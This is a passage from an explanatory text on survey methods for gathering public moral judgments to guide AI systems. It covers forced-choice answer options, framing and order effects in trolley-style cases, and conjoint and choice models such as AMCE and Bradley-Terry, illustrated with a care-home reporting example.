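When forced to choose, people who would rather flip a coin still lean toward the patient most respondents favor, though less strongly than everyone else. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People forced to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less, but when people could flip a coin, most did. A hospital system trained on the forced answers would learn to turn patients away over one drink a week, although most respondents did not think one drink should decide who gets the kidney.

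In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues looked for the reasons behind the coin flips. They gave 132 people 40 pairs of patients each and tested several mathematical models on the 106 who flipped a coin at least once. A model in which people flip when the patients seem about equally deserving predicted best for 29 of them, and one in which people flip when both patients seem highly deserving predicted best for 22. Twenty answers per person are too few to establish anyone's motive, but the results are a reason not to assume that all coin flips mean the same thing.

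### Which answers to offer

The dispute leaves some of the Moral Machine's findings stronger than others. Its users and Bigman and Gray's respondents agreed that cars should save more people. Under forced choice, people showed preferences based on gender and social status, but most chose equal treatment when they could, so these surveys give developers no mandate to program those preferences. Age is unresolved because the majority view changed with the answer options. Whether to favor people who obey the law is also unresolved, since a bare majority supported sparing them only under Bigman and Gray's second wording.

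Forced choice is still useful for finding out which way people lean. Psychologists who study bias need to know this, and so might an engineer who has already established that a factor should count and wants to know how much. But forced choice cannot establish that the factor should count, even when a car must hit somebody, because the car can still follow a rule that ignores who the victims are.

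Adding one vague alternative is not enough either, because people choose it for incompatible reasons. Someone who is indifferent between saving a man and saving a woman would accept a car that always saved women, but someone who wants equal treatment would not. Researchers can tell them apart by adding a small benefit to one option. If swerving toward the man would also avoid a dented fender, the indifferent person should prefer to save the woman, while someone who wants the choice made by lottery will probably still want that. People who refuse to choose because they think no machine should make the decision hold a different view again. They have not endorsed inaction, even though a car that does nothing stays in its lane.

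| Answer to offer | What a developer can conclude from it |
|---|---|
| "Both outcomes are equally acceptable." | Any way of breaking the tie will do |
| "The car must not take age into account." | Age is ruled out, but the car still needs a rule |
| "The car should choose at random, so each person has an equal chance of being killed." | The respondent accepts a lottery, including its result |
| "The car should stay in its lane and kill whoever is there." | The respondent accepts inaction, even if one person has no chance |
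| "The car should kill as few people as possible, and choose at random if the numbers are equal." | The respondent accepts a complete rule for these cases |
| "A car should not make this decision." | The respondent objects to the machine, and a follow-up question must ask what it should do if the accident happens anyway |
| "I don't know." | Nothing, and the answer should not count as support for any rule |

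A survey can present the seven answers in stages, first asking whether age may influence the car and then asking those who say no to choose among the impartial rules. Every answer should state the deaths it causes in equally plain words, because otherwise the most gently worded answer has an advantage. The answers should also include everything the real system could do. For example, a hospital algorithm can often pass a hard case to a doctor. A survey that omits this option may find a clear majority for one of two automatic decisions when most people would have preferred neither.

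Researchers should publish how many people chose each answer before they drop or combine any answers. If the sample is large enough, they can also randomly assign some participants to the forced-choice version, as Bigman and Gray did. The difference between the two versions shows how much of an apparent preference comes from people who would rather not have expressed one.

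## How wording and order change moral judgments

A survey can produce different results if the researcher rewords a case or shows the cases in another order, even if it offers every answer people want. A valence framing effect occurs when people judge the same outcome differently depending on whether the text presents it as a gain (lives saved) or a loss (lives lost). An order effect occurs when earlier cases change how a respondent judges a later one. These changes don't alter what happens to anyone in the case, so a rule built on one version of a survey may reflect the researcher's phrasing as much as the public's values.

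### The disease problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked people to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people in the United States, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
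|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One chance in three that all 600 will be saved, two in three that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One chance in three that nobody will die, two in three that all 600 will | 22% |

Both groups chose between the same two programs, since 400 people die if 200 of the 600 survive. Most people chose the safe program when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths. A health agency that surveyed only one group would have found a clear majority, but its results would not have shown that the majority depended on the wording.

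### How large the effect usually is

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined the results of 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described a moral choice both positively and negatively while keeping the expected outcome the same. To compare studies that used different scales, they expressed each effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread. In studies where each person read only one wording, the average effect was 0.50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). In studies where each person read both, it was 0.67, but that figure uses a different standard deviation, so the two are not comparable.

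To convert an effect of 0.50 into percentages, suppose people's approval of an act follows a bell curve and they say yes when it passes some threshold. If opinion is evenly divided overall, 60 percent will say yes under the favorable wording and 40 percent under the less favorable one. If 90 percent say yes under the favorable wording, 78 percent will under the less favorable one. An effect of this size can therefore reverse the majority on a close question but not on a lopsided one. By the same conversion, the gap between 72 and 22 percent in the original disease problem is an effect of about 1.4, nearly three times the average.

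Results also varied widely between studies, and McDonald and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of that variation to real differences rather than chance. Their estimates imply that if the true effects follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. Wording makes almost no difference at the bottom of that range, but at the top it turns an even split in public opinion into 71 to 29. Developers therefore can't correct for framing by subtracting a standard amount, and have to test each survey's wording.

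The team found little that predicted which studies show large effects. The average effect was 0.52 for students and 0.46 for other people, and 0.50 both online and in person. Scenarios with lives at risk averaged 0.51 and others 0.43, a difference that could also be due to chance. Only the choice of scenario clearly mattered. The original disease problem averaged 0.55, and all other scenarios averaged 0.46.

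The evidence in that comparison is also narrow, because 207 of its 243 effects came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, such as one with a different catastrophe. The modified versions averaged 0.53, so the remaining 36 effects must have been smaller on average, at about 0.3 by a rough calculation. Some philosophers would exclude the disease problem because participants say which program they favor, without any mention of right or wrong. McDonald and colleagues included it because they consider a decision about other people's lives a moral one.

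Published studies probably exaggerate the effect too. Small studies that found small effects were largely missing from the literature, and many results were right at the threshold for statistical significance. We would expect this pattern if journals reject weak results or researchers adjust their analyses until the results are significant. McDonald and colleagues used a standard method to fill in the 93 studies that seemed to be missing, and the average effect fell to 0.22. On an evenly divided question, that would be 54 percent against 46. The method is partly guesswork, because real differences between studies can create the same lopsided pattern. The average shift on a close question is probably between 9 and 20 percentage points.

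### Which judgment moves when the order changes

Thomson's switch and footbridge cases show order effects most clearly. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) reports an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello. Among people who saw the switch case first, 94 percent found it acceptable to turn the trolley and 34 percent thought it was obligatory. Among those who had already judged the footbridge case, the figures were 78 and 11 percent. Order made little difference to judgments about pushing the man, which 46 percent found acceptable in one order and 48 percent in the other.

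Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that this asymmetry is general. They claim that order affects judgments of an act only when people normally accept that act and it comes immediately after one they reject. In their experiment, 32 percent said the trolley should not be turned when the most acceptable case came first, and 68 percent said so when the least acceptable came first. Answers about the push hardly changed. With only 25 people in each order, the true difference on the trolley question could be anywhere from about 10 to 62 points.

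A likely explanation is that people want to be consistent but are surer about some cases than others. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that turning the trolley also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly. But approving of turning the trolley first doesn't lead people to approve of the push, because it seems wrong to them whatever came before. So in a survey about AI, one repellent vignette could lower the ratings of milder ones that follow it.

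The order of cases can even reverse the majority judgment, as it did for Thomson's loop case, in which the trolley stops only because it hits the one man. Demaree-Cotton reports that in a study by Liao and colleagues, 34 percent denied that turning the trolley is permissible after reading the switch case, compared with 56 percent after reading the footbridge case. The philosopher Mike Otsuka has suggested that his colleagues accept turning the trolley in the loop case partly because they first encountered that case alongside the switch case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

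Order also affects judgments of everyday cases. Haidt and Baron described a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling her. In one version the two were strangers, and in another they were friends. Of respondents who read the version about strangers first, 88 percent rated lying to a friend as worse, compared with only 66 percent of those who read the version about friends first.

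### Expertise and reflection as remedies

If these effects come from inexperience, people who think about such cases for a living should resist them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this with philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The table shows how many rated the acts in a switch-type case and a footbridge-type case as equally good or bad.

| Group | Switch case first | Footbridge case first |
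|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| The 91 philosophers with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Changing the order shifted every group's judgments by 15 to 25 points, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The results were broadly the same for cases about moral luck and about harming someone through action or inaction.

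In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), the researchers then tried to make the effects go away. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch case and one other, in which the agent either pushed a hiker into the path of a runaway boxcar or pulled a lever to drop a person there through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neither.

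| Act | Average when judged first | Average when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping the person | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing the hiker | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Order changed ratings of flipping the switch the most. On average, participants considered it somewhat good if they read about it first and very slightly bad if they read about it second. Ratings of the other two acts also changed, but less, so the rule proposed by Wiegmann and colleagues holds only roughly.

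Participants also judged versions of the disease problem. In the first version they saw, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described the outcomes as deaths, and 32 percent did when it described them as lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. These gaps of 47 and 40 points are far larger than the average in the meta-analysis.

Half of the participants were asked to reflect on arguments on both sides and on other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants. Reflection changed their answers, since 39 percent rated the two boxcar cases the same, compared with 54 percent of the others. But the effects of order and wording were just as large for them as for the others.

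Philosophers who said they were familiar with these cases, had expertise in them or had held stable opinions about them beforehand were affected at least as much as other philosophers. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two boxcar cases alike rose from 26 to 56 percent when the switch came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42 to 52 percent. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect even a small advantage of philosophers over other academics, but it was less able to detect an advantage limited to specialists.

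Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found slightly more favorable results for experts. Their preregistered experiment tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one vignette, a shark is swimming toward five swimmers, and Carl can save them by making noises that draw it toward himself, but a fisherman is in its path. Respondents rated whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The difference in wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. Framing affected both groups in a version of the disease problem.

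Horvath and Wiegmann regard the shark result as a real advantage for philosophers, though they add that nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which framings philosophers would resist. But an effect that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, and across all five vignettes the difference between them was not significant. A company that replaces a public survey with a panel of ethicists may get better arguments, but it still has to test whether wording and order change the panel's answers.

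### Effects on general principles

Developers could ask people about principles instead of cases, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether this avoids the problem. They used the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect. Many philosophers use it to explain why one may turn the trolley but not push the man. At the end of the 2012 survey, participants said whether killing one person as a means of saving several was better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect.

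Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen the switch case first, compared with 46 percent if they had seen the footbridge case first. The researchers also varied the order of two cases about moral luck. Seventy percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the order of both pairs encouraged them to judge the paired cases differently, compared with 28 percent when both orders encouraged them to judge the cases alike. Among specialists in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. Schwitzgebel concludes that some philosophers were picking a principle to justify verdicts that the order of the cases had influenced. Non-philosophers' answers did not follow this pattern, perhaps because they saw no connection between the doctrine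 and cases they had read much earlier.

The 2015 study failed to replicate this result. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine at almost the same rate in both orders, 59 and 62 percent. However, the study differed from the original by leaving out the moral luck cases, adding the disease problem and asking half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part in conditions close to the original, too few to settle the matter.

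In the 2015 study, people's endorsement of the doctrine did vary with which cases they had read. Among participants who were not philosophers, 60 percent endorsed it after reading about the push and 50 percent after reading about the trapdoor. This difference has no basis in the doctrine, since both victims die as a means of stopping the boxcar. The push probably made people see a larger moral difference between the two cases they had read, which they could then use the doctrine to justify. Researchers who want the public's view of a principle should therefore ask some respondents about it before showing them any cases.

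### Whether these shifts make the judgments unreliable

Some critics deny that the two wordings of the disease problem mean the same thing. David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure program is better in the first version, and respondents who change their choice do so sensibly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that each wording should then have had the same effect whether it came first or second. Instead, people who saw the second wording after the first gave answers closer to their earlier ones. Experts who know that the numbers are meant to be exact should also have shown a smaller effect, but they didn't. These replies count against Mandel's reading as a full explanation, though some respondents may still read the numbers his way. Writing "exactly 200" would help prevent this.

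Order raises a similar question, because people can learn something from an earlier case. Respondents who see the footbridge case first may notice that turning the trolley also kills a man who was in no danger. If so, their harsher judgment of the switch case is better informed. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish this kind of updating from a true order effect, in which people who have seen all the same material still end up with different views depending on the order. They argue that the usual case against moral intuitions confuses the two. There is good evidence for updating, but updating is not a fault. The evidence for true order effects is weak, and if they discredited moral judgment, they would also discredit memory, testimony and perception, which order affects too.

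Most of the results above come from ratings that people gave one case at a time, so they can't rule out updating. The shift in philosophers' endorsement of double effect is better evidence, because everyone had read every case by then, but that result failed to replicate. It also seems unlikely that an ethics professor learned anything new about trolley problems from a short survey. People can often check memory and perception against other evidence, and a survey researcher can similarly check whether a moral judgment stays the same when the order of the cases changes.

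Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds it puzzling that experts showed an order effect at all, since someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember her usual answer and give it whatever the order of the questions. Rini suggests that the philosophers who shifted may never have had a settled view, or may have had one that varied from one occasion to the next. Either way, their answers would not be the considered judgments on which philosophers try to build theories. The 2015 study, which was partly a response to this objection, found that people who reported stable opinions were no steadier than the rest. Self-reports are a weak test, though, because few professors will readily call their own views unstable.

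Demaree-Cotton accepts that these effects exist but argues that they leave most moral judgments unchanged. If 90 percent of people call an act right under one wording and 20 percent under another, she infers that 70 percent would have changed their verdict. She applied this method to 30 significant effects of wording and order, leaving out studies that asked people only for a choice or preference. The differences averaged about 20 percentage points, so she estimates that about 80 percent of judgments would have stayed the same. She adds that dilemmas are unusually hard cases, and that judgments about ordinary wrongs are probably more stable.

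Her calculation gives the minimum number of people whose judgments change with the wording, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 people would approve of an act under one wording and 40 under another. Only 20 people change if everyone who approves under the second wording also approves under the first, but all 100 change if no one approves under both. McDonald and colleagues make the related objection that a difference between two groups does not give the probability that a particular person's judgment depends on the wording.

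Demaree-Cotton pointed out that the older studies could not show whether framing sways everyone occasionally or a minority nearly every time. Showing the same people both versions of a vignette tests this directly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A developer collecting AI training data could look for a persistent minority and examine its answers separately, but if everyone is swayed occasionally, no group of respondents is safe to rely on.

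Wording and order can also change how strongly people hold a verdict without changing the verdict. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that such changes are a problem for moral philosophy even if few people switch from right to wrong. They are a bigger problem for a developer who trains a system on ratings, because the system learns from the numbers. But a rating can also change because the respondent uses the scale differently. After reading a horrifying case, someone may rate a mild wrong 4 instead of 5. That can't explain the switch results, because respondents judged flipping the switch to be worse after reading about the push, and contrast with the push would have made it seem better.

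The amount of change a developer can accept depends on how they will use the answers. If 80 percent of judgments stay the same when the wording or order changes, that may be enough for a report on public opinion or for a rule that nine in ten people support, but it isn't enough to choose between two options when 52 percent favor one.

### Controls for wording and order

The care-home researcher can write the main outcome in two ways. One vignette says that of 100 residents in Mrs. Novak's position, exactly 70 will avoid hospital treatment if the system tells the nurse. The other says that exactly 30 will need hospital treatment even if it does. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, read each wording. A sentence that gives both numbers is fairer than either alone, but it is a third wording, and the researcher can't assume that it is neutral. The answer options need to be varied in the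 same way, as the dispute over how to phrase equal treatment for the Moral Machine's pedestrians showed. Researchers can also test language models with paired wordings.

Many surveys recruit too few people to detect a difference between wordings. On a closely divided question, a survey needs about 100 people per wording for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 20 percentage points. For a shift of 9 points, the average after the correction for missing studies, it needs nearly 500 per wording. A study that found "no framing effect" may therefore have been too small to detect one.

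The care-home respondents already see their vignettes in random order, which keeps position from favoring any one vignette. The researcher should also record the order each person saw, so that an analyst can check how position affected the ratings. Without random order, the effect of a case's position can't be separated from the effect of its content. In the Finnish broadcaster's survey about lifeguards, for example, nobody can tell how much seeing the drunk boaters first influenced people's ratings of the crash with the motor fault.

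But randomizing only averages an order effect. Suppose 70 percent of respondents accept the system telling the nurse if they have not yet seen a disturbing case, and 50 percent accept it if they have. The disturbing cases might be ones in which the system announces Mrs. Novak's condition to the other residents. With every order equally likely, the overall result depends on how many such cases are in the deck:

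| Disturbing cases in the deck | Respondents who see the nurse case before any of them | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 70% |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 57% |
| 7 | 1 in 8 | 52.5% |

Each of these figures mixes two answers in proportions the researcher set by choosing the deck, so none is the public's true level of acceptance with the bias removed. A larger sample makes the figure more precise but doesn't bring it closer to either answer.

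Comparisons between cases can have the same problem. In the 2015 boxcar study, the push scored about 2.0 points worse than the switch among people who saw the switch first, but only about 1.3 points worse among those who saw it second. The overall averages differ by 1.6 points, and reporting only that figure hides that the moral difference between the acts seemed much larger in one order than in the other.

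Researchers can remove the influence of earlier cases by analyzing only the first vignette each person judged. In the 2015 study, the gap between first judgments was 2.3 points, larger than the gap in either order. The psychologist Marc Hauser used only first answers when he reported results from his online Moral Sense Test, and he found opinion evenly split on a case very like Thomson's loop. This method leaves most of the data unused. With decks of eight, the care-home survey would keep 300 of its 2,400 ratings, and its margins of error would be nearly three times as wide. The first answer also isn't necessarily the best one, since people may judge more carefully once they have something to compare. A researcher who wants informed judgments can let respondents read all the vignettes before rating any of them and revise their ratings at the end. If order still matters after that, learning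 probably isn't the explanation.

Finally, the researcher should report a range instead of a single number. The two wordings and two positions, first or after a disturbing case, make four versions of the nurse vignette. If acceptance runs from 48 percent in the least favorable version to 74 percent in the most favorable, readers need both figures. They also need the group sizes, because chance alone creates a range. If 300 respondents are split into four groups of 75 and opinion is evenly divided, the highest and lowest groups will typically differ by about 12 points even if wording and order have no effect.

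A developer can then compare the range with the support the rule needs. If the care home requires a simple majority and support is at least 60 percent in every version, the choice of version doesn't matter. If the range runs from 48 to 74 percent, the survey hasn't shown that most people want the system to tell the nurse. The developer could look for a rule that gets a majority in all four versions, such as having the system ask Mrs. Novak again before it tells anyone.

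## Estimating how much each feature matters

The care-home researcher has 2,400 ratings and wants to know how much each feature of a case changes them. Most studies report one number per feature, such as "a request for secrecy lowers support for telling someone by 20 points". That number is an average over many cases and people, and it can mislead a developer who doesn't know which cases and people it covers.

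### The average marginal component effect

Suppose the researcher counts a rating of 5 or more as support for telling someone, and gets these invented results:

| Resident | Support without a request for secrecy | Support with a request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the risk | 70% | 40% | −30 points |
| Cannot understand it because of dementia | 85% | 75% | −10 points |

Half of the vignettes describe residents with mental capacity and half describe residents without it, so the request lowers support by 20 points on average. This is its average marginal component effect (AMCE), a measure that Hainmueller and colleagues introduced for conjoint experiments. The definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) can be written like this for the care home:

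AMCE = Σ [Ȳ(request, a) − Ȳ(no request, a)] × π(a)

The term a is one combination of all the other features, such as high risk, dementia, the nurse and 95 percent certainty. Ȳ is the share of people who would support telling someone in that case, and π(a) is how often the combination occurs. For each combination, the researcher subtracts support without the request from support with it, multiplies the difference by π(a), and adds up the results. In a paired choice, Ȳ is the probability that people choose a profile, averaged over the random features of the other profile.

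When researchers assign every feature independently at random, the difference between two averages estimates the AMCE. Awad and colleagues list the assumptions behind this estimate. A person's answer to a case must not depend on earlier cases or on which option appears on the left. Researchers must assign the features at random, and every combination in the average must be able to occur.

Order effects break the first of these assumptions, so Awad and colleagues estimated the Moral Machine's effects separately for each of the 13 positions in a session, and the estimates hardly changed between positions. The last assumption failed for some features because a passenger cannot cross the road illegally, so they estimated the effect of obeying the signal from pedestrians alone and compared passengers with pedestrians only in accidents without signals.

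### How the mix of cases changes the average

If 90 percent of the residents in the vignettes had mental capacity, the same respondents with the same opinions would produce a different AMCE:

0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × (−10) = −28 points

The AMCE changes with the mix because the request's effect depends on capacity. If the request lowered support by 20 points in both groups, the AMCE would be the same for any mix.

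Most researchers give every level the same chance of appearing. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, found this in 88 percent of the political science articles it reviewed from 2014 to 2018. One of its examples is an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people chose between imaginary political candidates. Being a woman made almost no difference to a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen. But two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of 296 real Republican legislators.

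When de la Cuesta and colleagues gave the imaginary candidates the features of real members of Congress, they estimated that being a woman lost Republican candidates 2.0 points and gained Democratic candidates 5.7. These figures come from simulations based on a model of the original answers. They also reweighted the original answers, combining candidates for Congress and president. The estimates again had opposite signs for the two parties, but both 95 percent intervals included zero. The example is therefore better evidence that the mix of features can matter than of how much it mattered here. For presidential candidates, the mix mattered little because the effect of gender hardly depended on their other features.

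De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend drawing cases at their real frequencies, since reweighting afterward makes the estimates less precise. In the care home, this would leave only 240 of the 2,400 ratings for residents with dementia. If the system can find out who has capacity, an even split is better, because the engineers need the two separate effects, not the average. If it can't, they need an average over the residents the system will deal with, who are those who stop taking their tablets. Dementia may be more common among them than in the home as a whole.

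### Several answers from one person

Instead of counting ratings of 5 or more as support, researchers can analyze the ratings themselves with a multilevel regression, which separates differences between people from differences between vignettes. For respondent i and vignette j:

ratingᵢⱼ = b₀ + b₁ × requestᵢⱼ + b₂ × capacityᵢⱼ + … + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The b terms are average effects, as in the equation for the drug-use ratings. The term uᵢ is the amount by which this person rates everything higher or lower than other people do. The term eᵢⱼ is whatever remains, including any inconsistency in the person's answers.

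The model assumes that the effects add up and that the step from 2 to 3 on the rating scale means as much as the step from 5 to 6. It also assumes that uᵢ and eᵢⱼ roughly follow bell curves centered on zero, and that only the features and uᵢ link one person's ratings. Random decks ensure that strict and lenient people don't get systematically different cases.

The term uᵢ is needed because answers from one person are not independent. If every respondent gave the same rating to all eight vignettes, the 2,400 ratings would contain no more information than 300. Usually the truth lies in between. Let ρ be the share of the unexplained variation that comes from differences between people:

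ρ = variance of u ÷ (variance of u + variance of e)

With m ratings per person, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times what it would be if every rating came from a different person. If ρ is one-third and m is eight, that factor is 3.33, so the 2,400 ratings measure the average about as precisely as one rating from each of 720 people.

When a feature varies within each deck, repeated answers can help researchers estimate its effect, because each person's general strictness cancels out. But people also differ in how much they care about secrecy. Researchers can allow for this by replacing b₁ with b₁ + vᵢ, where vᵢ is how much the effect for person i differs from the average. Leaving out vᵢ may make the reported margins of error too small.

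Paired choices add another kind of dependence, because choosing one option means rejecting the other. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 14,239 people to compare nine pairs of proposals each for regulating AI. It counts 256,302 evaluated proposals, but these come from 128,151 choices, and only the people are independent of one another. Awad and colleagues dealt with both kinds of dependence by clustering their standard errors by respondent, which treats all of one person's answers as a single block. Readers should check for this clustering whenever a study reports far more answers than people.

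### The Bradley-Terry model for paired choices

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each option a score, s, and predicts choices from the scores:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(s_A) ÷ [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)]

Applying the function exp to an option's score gives a positive number, which can be called the option's strength. When people compare two options, the predicted chance that they choose one is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. In an invented example about the care-home system, the model gives a strength of 6 to asking Mrs. Novak again first, 2 to telling the nurse and 1 to telling her daughter. The model then predicts that 75 percent of people will prefer asking her over telling the nurse, since 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75. Similarly, it predicts that 67 percent will prefer telling the nurse over telling the daughter, and 86 percent will prefer asking Mrs. Novak over telling the daughter.

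The researcher writes each option's score as a sum, s = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where each x records whether the option has a feature and each b is the estimated weight of that feature. A weight's effect in percentage points depends on how likely the option already was to be chosen. For example, a weight of 0.69 doubles the odds of being chosen, which raises a 50 percent chance to 67 percent but a 90 percent chance only to 95 percent.

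The basic model assumes that choices are independent and that each option has one score, the same for everybody and in every comparison. It fails badly if people rank the options in conflicting ways. Suppose a third of respondents rank three options in the order asking, nurse, daughter; a third rank them nurse, daughter, asking; and a third rank them daughter, asking, nurse. Two-thirds then rank asking above the nurse, two-thirds rank the nurse above the daughter, and two-thirds rank the daughter above asking. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, so the model would give all three options the same score and predict an even split in every pair. Researchers should compare the model's predictions with the actual percentages, and let the weights differ between people if the two don't match.

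### Why an average is not a majority

Suppose 100 people choose between two systems for a care home. One reports every missed tablet to the family and the other doesn't. Each system's price is low or high at random. Forty people always choose the system that reports. The other 60 prefer the system that doesn't report, but they choose the cheaper one whenever the prices differ.

| Prices | Share of pairs | People who choose the reporting system |
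|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | 40 |
| Reporting system is cheaper | 1/4 | 100 |
| Reporting system is more expensive | 1/4 | 40 |

On average, 55 of the 100 choose the reporting system and 45 choose the other. The reporting system leads by 10 percentage points, although most people oppose reporting.

The AMCE here is 10 points. As with the Moral Machine's accidents, it would be halved, to 5 points, if half of the pairs matched on the feature. Neither number is the share of people who want reporting.

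Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik started a debate among political scientists by showing that a feature can have a positive AMCE even when a majority opposes it. They concluded that the measure reveals little about the questions political scientists usually ask. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) accepts that this warning applies to its own conjoint data. It explains that the AMCE combines the direction and intensity of people's preferences, so its sign can be the opposite of the majority's preference.

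Defenders of the AMCE reply that every average works this way. A drug that saves a few lives can have a good average effect on health even if it gives most patients a mild headache. They also argue that election studies should take intensity into account, because real candidates differ in many ways at once. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but handedness would decide almost no votes. The AMCE of handedness would be close to zero, correctly predicting its effect on a candidate's share of the vote.

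Ganter takes a position between the two. As Poliscidata summarizes the argument, researchers use forced-choice conjoint experiments to learn both what people prefer and what makes a profile more likely to be selected. The AMCE is suited to studying selection but is problematic for studying preferences.

Other researchers try to recover the missing information from the same data. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate how the weights in a choice model vary with respondents' characteristics. *Example: Candidate Choice*, a guide to software for this method, applies it to an experiment in which 1,191 people each made three choices between political candidates. The average effect of a candidate's gender was close to zero. The model estimates that 53.5 percent of respondents leaned toward women and 46.5 percent toward men,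 with Democrats and Republicans leaning in opposite directions. But the software's experimental diagnostic indicates that three choices per person are too few to estimate how preferences are distributed. The difference between the parties is more credible than the exact percentages because it averages over many people in each party.

For elections, the defenders have the better argument, because researchers want to predict vote shares. A developer is often in a different position. If the care home has already bought its system and only has to decide whether to switch on reporting, price no longer matters, and 60 of the 100 people want reporting left off, which a direct question about reporting would have revealed.

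The AMCE also does not measure how strongly people feel. In the example, it shows only how often reporting outweighs price. If the survey had not mentioned price, the same 100 people would have rejected reporting by 60 to 40.

### Interactions and absolute prohibitions

In the care-home results, the request and mental capacity interact, because the request lowers ratings by 30 points in one group and by 10 in the other. The interaction is the 20-point difference between these effects. Each effect is estimated from only half of the ratings, so the interaction's margin of error is about twice as wide as that of an average effect, and the researcher needs roughly four times as many ratings to estimate it with the same precision.

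A small survey can miss a large interaction. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* justified its additive model by the absence of significant interactions, which is more persuasive with 14,239 respondents than it would be with 300. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* specified in advance the largest change in a feature's effect that would still be negligible. Researchers can use such a limit to test whether an interaction is small, rather than assuming so because they failed to find one.

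Some moral views are hard to represent with an additive model, which sums the value of each feature. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies of moral decisions and choice models. They warn that additive models, the usual kind, can mislead policymakers when people follow duties, rules of thumb or emotions. For example, someone may think a patient has a right to care even if treating that patient reduces the total benefit.

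Suppose a respondent believes that the system must never tell anyone if a resident with capacity has asked it not to. Without a request, the respondent finds telling more acceptable as the risk rises. The table compares this person's invented ratings with the closest additive model:

| Risk | Actual rating, no request | Actual rating, request | Model, no request | Model, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
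| Low | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| High | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The model predicts a rating of 0 on a scale that starts at 1. It also predicts that a higher risk makes telling more acceptable after a request, although this person's rating doesn't change. If the engineers applied the model to a more extreme case, a large enough benefit would outweigh the request. The same is true of every prohibition in an additive model, including those that people regard as absolute. A very large negative weight can act like an absolute prohibition within the range of cases the survey covers, but a large enough benefit outside that range would still outweigh it.

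Averaging across respondents hides prohibitions further. Suppose one in five respondents hold this absolute view and the request doesn't affect the others' ratings. At high risk, the request lowers the average rating from 7 to 5.8. A developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that everyone minds a little.

Adding an interaction between the request and risk would fix the model in the table. If the prohibition holds regardless of the other features, the model needs an interaction with each of them, or a rule that rejects the act before the features' effects are added up. Researchers can look for respondents who give the lowest rating to every case of a certain kind. They should also include a case with a very large benefit, since a respondent who rejects the act when the resident risks a hospital stay may accept it when the resident would otherwise die. Smeele and colleagues suggest using machine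 learning to find such patterns without specifying them in advance, but they offer this as a research agenda rather than a tested solution.

### Comparing groups of respondents

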